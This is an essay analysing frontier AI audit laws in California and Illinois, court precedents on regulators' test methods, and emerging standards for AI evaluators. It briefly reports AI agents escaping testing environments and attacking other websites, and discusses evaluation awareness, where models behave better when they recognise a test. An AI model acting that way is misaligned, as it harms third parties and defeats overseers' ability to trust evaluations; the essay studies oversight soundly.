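Until late August 2026, SB 813 would have had the state write the standards. In the version the Assembly committee analysed in July, a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would have set two kinds of standard. Minimum compliance standards would have tested whether a system met state law, and advanced safety standards whether it substantially exceeded the legal minimum and reflected emerging best practice. Outside experts could have submitted advanced standards for the commission to evaluate. Its members would have included two business representatives, an academic who studies AI safety, representatives of workers and civil society, the head of the state accountancy board and the Attorney General.

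The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could judge technical standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport, while established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. It also complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the commission would have had working groups and could have adapted other bodies' standards. The second was harder to answer, because companies could have come under pressure to follow a standard without a clear way to challenge it.

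Amendments on 24 August removed both kinds of standard and the commission that would have turned the working groups' advice into standards, but kept the working groups. The amendments also made clear that no company has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. GovBuddy's summary of the law still describes the commission, so the statute is the better source on SB 813.

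### The software industry's objections

In a letter the next day, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill. Its best objection was that applicants propose their own benchmarks and the bill contains no meaningful criteria for deciding whether those benchmarks are technically sound. This is also true of the enacted text, which does not require an applicant to show that anyone has validated its methods, that it has done comparable work before or that a recognised body has accredited it. The agency has the power to add such requirements and could do so when it publishes its criteria in 2027.

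The association also argued that state designation was premature and could favour particular methods before the field had matured. This objection is hard to reconcile with its complaint that the bill has too few criteria for judging methods, since stricter criteria would also favour some methods over others. The law partly addresses the timing concern by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and practice change.

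The association wanted California to build on the work of international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and it pointed to more than 20 AI standards from one joint committee. The law requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards and to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards "to the extent practicable". California can therefore depart from them, as the association feared. However, the number of published AI standards does not show that any of them contains an adequate test of whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack.

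The association is also right to object to the phrase "a standard identified under this chapter." A court may treat an audit that followed such a standard as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but the law does not establish who formally identifies a standard, or how. A working group's recommendation might be enough, or the agency might have to publish a list.

Instead of outside audits, the association recommended risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. These are cheaper and companies already use them for privacy, but they let each company choose and apply its own method, which is the problem outside audits are supposed to address. OpenAI appears to disagree with its trade association, since the Assembly committee reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the mandatory audits in Illinois.

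### California's registry of auditors

AB 1405, which became law on the same day as SB 813, regulates a wider group. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first register with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The term probably excludes a hacking evaluation that a developer commissions for its own purposes.

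The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards appropriate to the system, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". For frontier AI, that exception could cover most of an auditor's work. The auditor decides whether a suitable standard exists. The auditor must then give the client a signed statement that the audit met the law's requirements and a description of the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in evidence or access.

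Registration is mainly a disclosure system. An auditor files a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards the auditor applies and gives the basis for any claim that its protocols are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency publishes this information, although the auditor may redact trade secrets. Clients could use it to compare auditors, and critics to challenge claims of accuracy. The agency does not have to approve the procedure, and it must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement.

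Unlike the Illinois agency, California's can adopt regulations that are "reasonably necessary" to carry out the law. It could plausibly specify which industry standards count as widely recognised. An auditor might object that a standard chosen by an agency is not one that the industry recognises, and the law does not resolve this. The agency has clearer authority over professional conduct, because registered auditors must follow any further standards it adopts on independence, objectivity, integrity and competence.

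The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the law, but it must first give written notice of its reasons and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the decision. It refers violations by licensed accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. Accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy AB 1405's rules on reports and independence. They must still meet its rule on industry standards, so an accounting firm can't treat compliance with accounting standards as proof that it tested a model properly.

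As enacted, AB 1405 sets the agency's deadline for the registry at 1 January 2029 and bans unregistered audits from the same day. Accounts of the deadline conflict because earlier drafts of the bill said 1 January 2027 and Governor Newsom later added other dates. In an executive order on 18 September 2026, he told the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order should not affect the date of the ban, which is fixed by statute.

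### Why other state laws stopped short of audits

Of the three main state laws on frontier AI, only Illinois's requires an independent audit of a developer's compliance. California's SB 53, from 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Illinois uses the same words for its frameworks. Under all three laws, the developer therefore makes the first decision about which testing practices to follow.

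California has come close to requiring AI audits more than once. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers also removed audit requirements from bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots.

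The committee concluded in July 2026 that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and which standards they must apply. Legislators hesitate to require audits without standards, but auditors and developers have less reason to agree on standards until audits are required. Illinois got past this problem by requiring audits first. The EU did the same for online platforms, where auditors had to write their own criteria, and the first Illinois auditors may have to do so too.

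A legislature can also require audits and have an official set the rules. Two bills on companion chatbots before California's legislature that July would have had the Attorney General set professional standards for auditors by regulation, and would then have required chatbot operators to get an audit every year.

### State standards return to the agenda

In his September order, Newsom also asked for advice on whether to place independent auditors inside AI labs and whether to require outside verification of developers' safety frameworks, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The resulting report, published on 18 November 2026, recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).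 It also recommended requiring companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Four experts advised on the report: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

These proposals would reverse the two main concessions lawmakers made in August, when they gave up state standards and kept audits voluntary. CalMatters attributed the September order to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and attacked other companies' websites. The technical problem remained, and the Chamber of Commerce could again ask whether a small public body has the expertise to write standards for so many uses.

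The report partly addresses this objection, because the state standards would refer to national and international ones, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also recommends licensing IVOs and considering whether officials should assign evaluations to auditors. Assignment would affect audit methods as well as auditors' independence, because a developer could no longer choose an IVO for its easier test.

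A specific baseline would settle more disputes over method than a general one. If California required developers to show that a model gives novices no serious help with cyberattacks, developers and auditors could still disagree about how many attempts a test should include. A rule that specified ten attempts would settle that disagreement, at least until attackers' habits changed.

The recommendations have no legal force by themselves. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

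### Federal policy and the future of state rules

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August for developers to engage with the government before they release frontier models. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Federal testers may influence what developers regard as good practice, but developers can decline to take part.

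The executives' September pledge to use outside auditors is also voluntary, and each company still has to agree the tests with its auditor.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would go much further. As the Assembly committee describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and set their "standards of practice". Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance, as in Illinois, but would also judge whether the developer's framework and risk controls were adequate. In the earlier example, a federally licensed IVO could criticise the framework for allowing only one attempt, even if the developer had followed it.

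Anthropic proposed a similar extension of the auditor's job that month. Under its policy framework, which the committee quotes, an independent evaluator would review the rigour of the analysis in a developer's risk report and publish any disagreement with the report's main claims. The government would develop standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory third-party testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. These proposals would settle which risks are tested and who may run the tests, but a standard or the evaluator would still have to determine which tests to use.

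Congress could also override state laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft released in the same week as Trump's order, apparently the Obernolte and Trahan bill, would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws. If the final wording covered frontier audits, the Illinois duty could lapse even with a weaker federal replacement. The administration has also challenged state AI rules in court. The Department of Justice intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

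Illinois lets developers comply with federal laws, regulations or guidance instead of the state Act, once the state agency has designated them. The agency must designate those that meet certain conditions, one of which is that they require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The June framework would presumably not meet this condition because it is voluntary. A statute along the lines of the Obernolte and Trahan draft might meet it, and developers that chose the federal route would then follow the federal centre's standards of practice. The Illinois agency would thus have approved a federal audit standard, although it has no power to define one itself.

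## Whether a regulator can impose a test method alone

A regulator can impose a test method without the industry's agreement if a statute gives it the power and the test survives a challenge in court. Judges in the United States and the European Union try not to choose between rival tests themselves, but they do strike down official ones. Their rulings on crash-test dummies, vacuum cleaners and car emissions are probably the best guide to how they would treat a compulsory test for frontier AI. On that evidence, a regulator should be able to answer yes to five questions before it acts:

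1. Does a statute give it the power to prescribe the method?
2. Has it followed the required procedure and disclosed the data behind the test?
3. Does the test measure what the statute names?
4. Would another laboratory get the same result?
5. Has it answered the serious objections?

### Power to prescribe the method

American agencies have only the powers that a legislature gives them. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves how far an agency's powers extend. They may still draw on the agency's reading, especially if it dates from the statute's enactment and has stayed the same since, but they do not have to adopt it.

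Regulators still have some discretion over technical matters. The Supreme Court noted that courts still review an agency's fact-finding and policy choices deferentially, and that Congress can give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". When Congress does so, the judge determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

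If Congress told an agency to set "appropriate tests" of hacking ability, and the statute left unclear whether that power covers testing a model with its safety filters switched off, a court would decide that question for itself. The agency would be more likely to win a dispute over whether ten attempts at each software flaw are better than one, because that is mostly a technical choice. *Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not control how California courts review a California agency's rules.

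A regulator with the power to write a test may not have the power to change the limit that the test enforces. After the Dieselgate scandal, in which carmakers used software to cheat laboratory tests, the EU began to measure cars' emissions on the road. The Euro 6 standard allowed 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The European Commission set the road-test limit at 168 mg (2.1 times the standard) and later 120 mg (1.5 times), to allow for what it considered statistical and technical uncertainties, according to the news site EUbusiness.

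Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the Commission's amendment of the Euro 6 limits. The General Court of the European Union, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled that the Commission had no power to amend them, according to *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018). The cities lost on appeal, but on a different point. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) reports the higher court's ruling that the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case. An adviser to the court had concluded that the Commission "unlawfully altered" the limits, according to Bloomberg's *Capital Cities Lose Last Round in EU Court Fight for Cleaner Air* (2022).

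The 2018 ruling is therefore no longer good authority, but no higher court has rejected its reasoning about the Commission's powers, and a regulator would be unwise to ignore it. Every measurement needs some tolerance for error. But if a statute banned models that succeed at one hacking task in five and the regulator, using the same multiple as the Commission, failed only those that scored 42% or more, critics could fairly say it had set a new limit.

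The outcome also shows that a lenient test is harder to challenge than a strict one. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ville de Paris and Others v. European Commission*, the Court of Justice made clear that low-emission zones do not violate the EU's testing framework, so the cities could still restrict dirty cars. A manufacturer can usually show that a test it must pass affects it directly, but people who fear that an AI test is too easy may struggle to show that it affects them directly. This gives a cautious regulator a reason to favor industry when in doubt.

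### Procedure and disclosure

In the United States, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it makes a rule. Comments on a test are of little use if nobody outside the agency has seen how it performed.

In 1973, the federal appeals court in Washington applied this principle to emission limits for new cement plants. The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed the limits in August 1971, based partly on tests at existing plants, and adopted them that December. It released the detailed test results and procedures only in April 1972, too late for companies to comment. The court objected to rules based on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows, and sent the limits back for further work.

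The court recognized that an agency sometimes cannot disclose everything at the start, for instance because of a statutory deadline. In that case, the agency should disclose material information as it becomes available and accept comments on it. Companies must normally raise any objections to the test with the agency before raising them in court.

The disclosure rule has weak support in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) cites a unanimous 1978 decision that courts generally cannot add procedures to those the statutes require. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, argued in a 2008 case that the disclosure rule conflicts with that principle. The majority applied the rule anyway and ordered the Federal Communications Commission to release parts of studies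 that it had redacted. A regulator would be reckless to design a test on the assumption that the Supreme Court will abandon the rule.

Publishing an AI test can ruin it, because developers could train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Publishing questions about biological weapons might also be dangerous. A regulator could publish the procedure, sample questions, the scoring rules and the results of trial runs, and let affected companies inspect the secret questions under a confidentiality order. That would address most complaints about hidden methods, but it might not satisfy a court that reads the 2008 decision strictly. The regulator would therefore do better to ask the legislature for express permission to keep the questions secret.

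An EU statute that delegates a power to the Commission can also set the procedure for using it. The 2010 energy-labelling directive required the Commission to assess the effects on manufacturers and users, and to consult interested parties, before it chose a measurement method. But the Commission's best-known defeat over a test method under that directive was about what the test measured rather than the procedure.

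### Measuring what the statute names

The directive required the Commission to design labels showing buyers how much energy a product consumes "during use". For vacuum cleaners, the Commission chose a test with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, objected that many rival models lose performance as they fill with dust, so they score better when tested empty than they would in someone's home.

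In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union annulled the whole labelling regulation. On an earlier appeal, the Court of Justice had ruled that the test conditions must be as close as possible to actual use, with the receptacle filled to some level. It had also distinguished the limits of the Commission's power from its discretion within those limits. "During use" was an essential element of the directive, so the Commission had no discretion to disregard it.

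The Commission argued that only a test with an empty receptacle produced comparable results in different laboratories. The General Court did not decide whether this was true. It held that a lawful test needed both a partly filled receptacle and scientifically valid results, and the Commission's test lacked the first. The judges added that if no valid test with dust existed, the Commission could have asked the EU's legislature to amend the directive. This rule is severe because it prevents a regulator from replacing what the statute names with something more convenient to measure, even if the regulator can measure nothing else well.

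Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages, but the General Court of the European Union rejected the claim in *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021). The court examined the main alternative test, in which the laboratory feeds dust into the machine until the machine signals that it is full, the pressure inside drops by 40%, or the dust reaches 100 grams per litre of capacity, whichever comes first. The test could therefore stop at different levels of fullness for two machines, which makes a comparison between them doubtful. A claim for damages requires that the Commission "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on its discretion, and the court held that, given such doubts, it had not.

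Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, thought the breach was serious enough for liability. The judges disagreed and dismissed Dyson's claim for good, as the court announced in *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024). They reasoned that an excusable difficulty in interpreting the law can keep a breach from being serious, even where the authority had no discretion to break the rule. Dyson had to sell its machines under an unlawful label from September 2014 to January 2019 and received no compensation. A developer that fails a flawed AI test could likewise win its case against the test and still lose several years of sales.

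The vacuum-cleaner experts also worried about cheating. When the Commission requested a European standard in 2004, it asked for methods that would, as far as possible, prevent anyone from programming a vacuum cleaner to recognise a test cycle and react to it. AI developers face a similar problem with evaluation awareness, although a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score may be accurate for test conditions but a poor guide to ordinary use, which is normally what matters in law.

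### Reproducible results

American carmakers defeated a crash test in 1972 because its main instrument, a dummy, was too loosely specified. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had ordered manufacturers to fit devices, in practice airbags, that protect people in a crash without any action on their part. A car passed if the forces on the dummy stayed below set limits in crashes such as a head-on collision with a barrier at 30 miles per hour. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit upheld the agency's decision to require such devices but struck down the dummy's specification.

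The statute required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". A federal appeals court took this to mean three things. A test must produce identical results under identical conditions, a rational procedure must be able to demonstrate the result, and compliance must depend on instrument readings instead of human opinion. The agency had taken its dummy specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a private body. The specification allowed the neck to be stiff or flexible, which changed the forces on the head. Two dummies could meet it and still record very different chest decelerations, and its description of the head was also too vague.

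The agency replied that the dummy was the best available. It also promised not to penalise a manufacturer whose car had passed a proper test but failed the agency's own, if a difference between dummies caused the conflicting results. The Sixth Circuit called this promise "illusory", because agency officials would have to judge whether the dummies were the cause. The court accepted that the government could force companies to invent a safety device, but held that it could not also make them invent the instrument for measuring that device.

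Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought that "objective" meant only measurable, and that the agency could set the injury limits first and develop the dummy with the industry's help. He feared that the majority's decision would postpone a life-saving device indefinitely. The agency was able to fix the specific defect quickly. It created a new set of dummy specifications in 1973, as Rhule recounts in a paper for the agency. Airbags became mandatory in all new American cars only in the late 1990s, but the dummy caused only a small part of that delay.

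A test of a language model cannot literally meet the *Chrysler* definition if the model's answers vary from run to run. A regulator could come close by fixing the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring program, then requiring two laboratories' scores to agree within a stated margin. This requirement would be easier to defend if the statute did not contain the word "objective", from which the court took its strict definition. A law that required only reliable tests would leave more room for statistical agreement.

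Human graders are a weak point in any such test. In the cement case, the agency also limited the opacity of a plant's smoke and relied on trained inspectors to judge it by eye. The companies produced a study in which six such inspectors all rated a plume with zero opacity above zero, and three put it above 20%, twice the legal limit. The court told the agency to show that people could measure 10% opacity with reasonable accuracy. A regulator that relies on biologists to grade a model's answers should first run an equivalent study, in which several graders score the same answers without seeing each other's marks.

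### Pass marks and chance

China has gone further than the EU or the American states in setting numerical requirements for AI tests. In 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee published basic security requirements for generative AI services. A provider must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The document lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and commercial violations. In separate tests, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

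A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, so compliance is formally voluntary. But under 2023 rules, providers whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, which gives them a strong reason to follow official guidance. Chinese companies also cannot sue directly to annul a generally binding administrative rule, so officials can choose numbers with much less fear of a case like Dyson's.

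Chance affects whether a system passes a test with a 90% pass mark. Suppose a system gives acceptable answers to 89% of all the questions a tester might ask, and the tester draws 1,000 of them independently. The expected score is 890. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically stray from the expected score, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 9.9. The passing score of 900 is therefore about one standard deviation above the expected score, and the system passes about one time in six.

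| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of scoring at least 900 out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The risk grows if a provider can retake the test. With three independent tries, the 89% system passes at least once about 42% of the time. The chance of a wrong pass on a single try falls to about 9% if the tester draws the 1,000 questions without repeats from a bank of 2,000 and the system's rate on that bank is 89%. But the test then measures performance only on that bank, and a provider that has seen the bank can prepare for it.

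A regulator can reduce these errors with a larger sample. With 10,000 independent questions, a system with a true rate of 89% would pass less than once in 1,000 tries. The regulator could instead keep the sample at 1,000 and raise the required score to about 916, so that a system with a true rate of exactly 90% would have at most a 5% chance of passing, but a system with a true rate of 92% would then fail about three times in ten. The regulator has to choose how to divide the risk of error between the public and the provider, since calculation alone can't settle it. It also has to explain that choice, because companies that narrowly fail will ask about it.

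### Objections and scientific uncertainty

An agency does not have to answer every complaint about its test. In the cement case, the court required a response only to criticisms that showed why a mistake might have mattered to the result. The engineer Ralph Striker made such a criticism. The agency had reported that one plant emitted 0.202 pounds of dust per ton of raw material, below the limit of 0.30. Striker calculated from the same test data that the correct figure was about 0.404, which would have put the plant over the limit.

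The agency lost because it had placed Striker's analysis in the file and never replied to it. The court said it was not competent to decide whether Striker was right. The agency's lawyers argued that the tests had not been the main basis for the limits, but the court refused to let them replace the agency's original reasons. An AI regulator in the same position would need to reply in writing, before any lawsuit, to a developer who showed that a scoring error had doubled its model's result.

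Agencies do much better in court when they admit what they do not know. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power plants to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, while acknowledging that this was uncertain. An appeals court rejected the assumption because it kept the uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, holding that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own field "at the frontiers of science".

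The commission had done a good deal to earn that deference, so the phrase does not mean that courts will accept almost any scientific judgment. The commission had described how water might enter the store after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human intrusion. It used the assumption for a limited purpose, and it offset any optimism by cautiously assuming elsewhere that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the store was sealed. An AI regulator could expect similar treatment if it published the weaknesses of its test and allowed for them in the pass mark, but it would have a weaker claim to deference if it presented a contested forecast as an established fact.

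*Loper Bright* does not appear to change this deference, since it concerns the meaning of statutes. Much will therefore depend on how lawyers frame a dispute. A developer will say that an argument about ten attempts is about the meaning of "dangerous capability", so that the judge decides it without deferring to the agency, while the agency will call it a scientific prediction.

### Private bodies as authors of the test

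Few agencies have enough specialists to write a frontier AI test, so a regulator may want to use one from a standards body, a nonprofit evaluator or a group of developers. American law allows this if the agency keeps control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

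The court confirmed this approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculates how much money the Federal Communications Commission needs to subsidise phone and internet services, and the agency uses the figures to set the fees that telecoms companies pay. The justices ruled by six votes to three that this did not unlawfully delegate power to the company, because it advises the commission, which makes the decisions.

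An agency could adopt a particular edition of a private AI test after taking public comments. A rule that required developers to pass whatever version a private group publishes next year would be much riskier, since the group could then change the law without the agency's approval. Federal rules on incorporating outside documents limit an agency to the edition it has approved. The agency also remains responsible for the quality of the outside documents it adopts. In the *Chrysler* case, the agency had already made the dummy compulsory when a subcommittee of the engineers' society warned in May 1971 that the specification could serve only as a guide, but the agency kept the requirement that October.

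The EU reaches a similar result by treating private standards as part of its law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder complained that stone under a youth centre had swelled and damaged the building. The Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone because the standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court held that the Commission was wrong to refuse two nonprofits access to four harmonised standards on toy safety, because people have an interest in reading the law that applies to them.

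A harmonised standard for testing frontier models would therefore be difficult to keep from the public. The standard could, however, specify how to construct and protect a secret set of questions without including the questions. The Commission can also accept a standard in part. When it published the reference for the vacuum-cleaner standard in 2014, it left out the section on dust-filled machines, as the General Court noted in Dyson's damages case. A private body had written that section, but the Commission chose to exclude it and bore the legal risk of doing so.

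### A compulsory hacking test

Suppose Congress tells a federal agency to set appropriate tests of whether frontier models give novices serious help with cyberattacks. The agency requires each developer to run its model on 200 unpublished software flaws, with the safety filters off and ten attempts at each flaw. Developers may not release a model that writes working attack code for 20% or more of the flaws.

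The agency's power to choose ten attempts looks secure, but its power to block a release does not, because Congress mentioned only tests. A judge would interpret the statute independently and might conclude that the agency can require a developer to measure and report a model's ability but cannot block its release based on the score. The agency should ask Congress for that power explicitly before it writes the rule.

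The test would be fairly reproducible, because a computer can check whether attack code works. But with only 200 flaws, a model whose true success rate is 18% would fail the test by reaching the 20% threshold about one time in four. The agency could use more flaws, or block a release only when the score is clearly above the threshold. A test of biological knowledge would be harder to defend, since nobody can safely check whether a model's instructions produce a working weapon, so graders would have to rely on opinion or on harmless substitutes.

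Developers' strongest argument would be that the score is a poor measure of the danger Congress named. The test measures what a model can do alone, but the statute concerns how much the model helps a novice. A model could write excellent attack code that a novice couldn't use, or fail on most of the unpublished flaws and still coach a novice through a known attack. Each developer would cite whichever example suited its model, and would add that novices never see a version without filters.

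The agency could instead recruit novices, give a randomly chosen half of them access to the model, and compare how far the two groups get with a practice attack. This test is much closer to the wording of the statute, but it is slow and expensive. The result would also depend on who took part, so two laboratories could easily get different results. The Commission faced a similar choice between testing machines empty, which is simpler and more consistent, and testing them full.

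An American court would probably give the agency some room to choose the simpler test. The agency would have to explain why it expects success on the 200 flaws to predict help for novices, publish the evidence against that view, and run at least a small trial with novices to check the prediction. Under the *Baltimore Gas* ruling, judges should then be slow to second-guess it. An EU regulator with the same mandate would have much less room if the courts treated help for novices as an essential element of the law. After the *Dyson* ruling, it might have to run the trial with novices or go back to the legislature.

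The agency should also plan for losing in court. The Sixth Circuit struck out only the paragraph on the dummy and kept everything that did not depend on it, although manufacturers got more time to fit the new devices. The General Court annulled the entire vacuum-cleaner regulation because all the information on the label came from the faulty test. If the agency puts other duties, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting the model's weights, in provisions that do not depend on the hacking score, a court could annul the test and leave those duties in force.

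## Writing a standard that auditors and developers share

An agency can adopt an outside test only if someone else has written one. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (November 2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues found no standards to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose AI. Several groups have since published documents, but most of these cover how auditors should behave or what their reports should contain. There is less guidance on how to run a test, and it would not settle whether a model should get one attempt at each software flaw or ten.

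### Who drafts and who votes

The best-known way to create a formal standard is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint subcommittee on AI wrote the standards that the Business Software Alliance wanted California to build on. The voting members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute, with one vote per country. Companies, universities and campaign groups cannot vote themselves, so they work through their country's committee or supply experts to the group that writes the draft. The table summarises the procedure in the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook.

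| Stage | Who acts | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries that take part in the subcommittee | Two-thirds of the votes, and four or five countries willing to supply experts |
| Drafting | A working group of experts | Agreement within the group, without a formal vote |
| Comment | The participating countries | Consensus, meaning no sustained opposition on important points |
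| Enquiry vote | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final vote | All national bodies | The same majorities, although a draft that needs no technical changes can skip this vote |
| Review | The participating countries | A decision at least every five years to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard |

Even when each country has one vote, large developers can have more influence than nonprofits because experts usually need an employer to pay for their time. A large developer can send staff to several working groups, while a nonprofit with ten evaluators may struggle to send anyone. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the organisations that write such standards as industry-led. Excluding developers would produce a worse text, because they know their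 own systems best, but they are also subject to the standard they help write. An auditor who wanted ten attempts in the standard would have to persuade enough national delegations, some of which would include developers' employees.

ISO committees normally plan for 18, 24 or 36 months between approving a project and publishing the standard. Under the one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues set for frontier systems, a model that leads the field when a 36-month project starts would stop counting as a frontier system about two years before the standard is published. They use the term "temporal mismatch" for this problem of standards changing over years while AI capabilities change within months.

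Informal groups can move faster, but they don't always. Nine countries and the EU took 20 months, from November 2024 to July 2026, to set up a network of AI institutes and complete its first guidance on evaluations. A group of evaluators published the first version of a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, and METR used it in a report in May 2026.

### Standards for the auditor

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers an AI company's management system: its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting mistakes. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify these companies, including the competence of their staff. Because 42001 lets the company choose its tests, a qualified certifier could still certify a developer whose tests give a model only one attempt at each flaw. A certificate is therefore good evidence that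 a developer has a process for managing risk, but weak evidence of what its model can do.

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is closer to the work of frontier auditors. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's main conditions. An evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the system, and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

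Under AEF-1, the auditor in the dispute over attempts could insist on ten attempts, and a developer that refused would be interfering with the auditor's analytic autonomy. The auditor would be equally free to choose one attempt. AEF-1 therefore helps settle who chooses the method, but it offers little help in judging whether the choice was good.

AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers whether evaluators simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In a METR assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer about simultaneous employment was "No". METR's disclosures apparently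 mentioned the talks anyway, and AEF-1 has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. But an auditor under pressure can overlook a general duty more easily than a direct question, which the forum could add without much trouble.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 prohibits the company under evaluation from controlling the assessor organisationally or financially, but does not expressly prohibit a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a developer that received a bad result from an assessor partly owned by its rival could easily cite that ownership to attack the result.

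The forum's membership raises a related concern. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping boards, former employees of AI companies and shared funding from effective altruist donors, who have paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Shared funding makes the drafters more likely to have the same blind spots, though it does not make a standard wrong.

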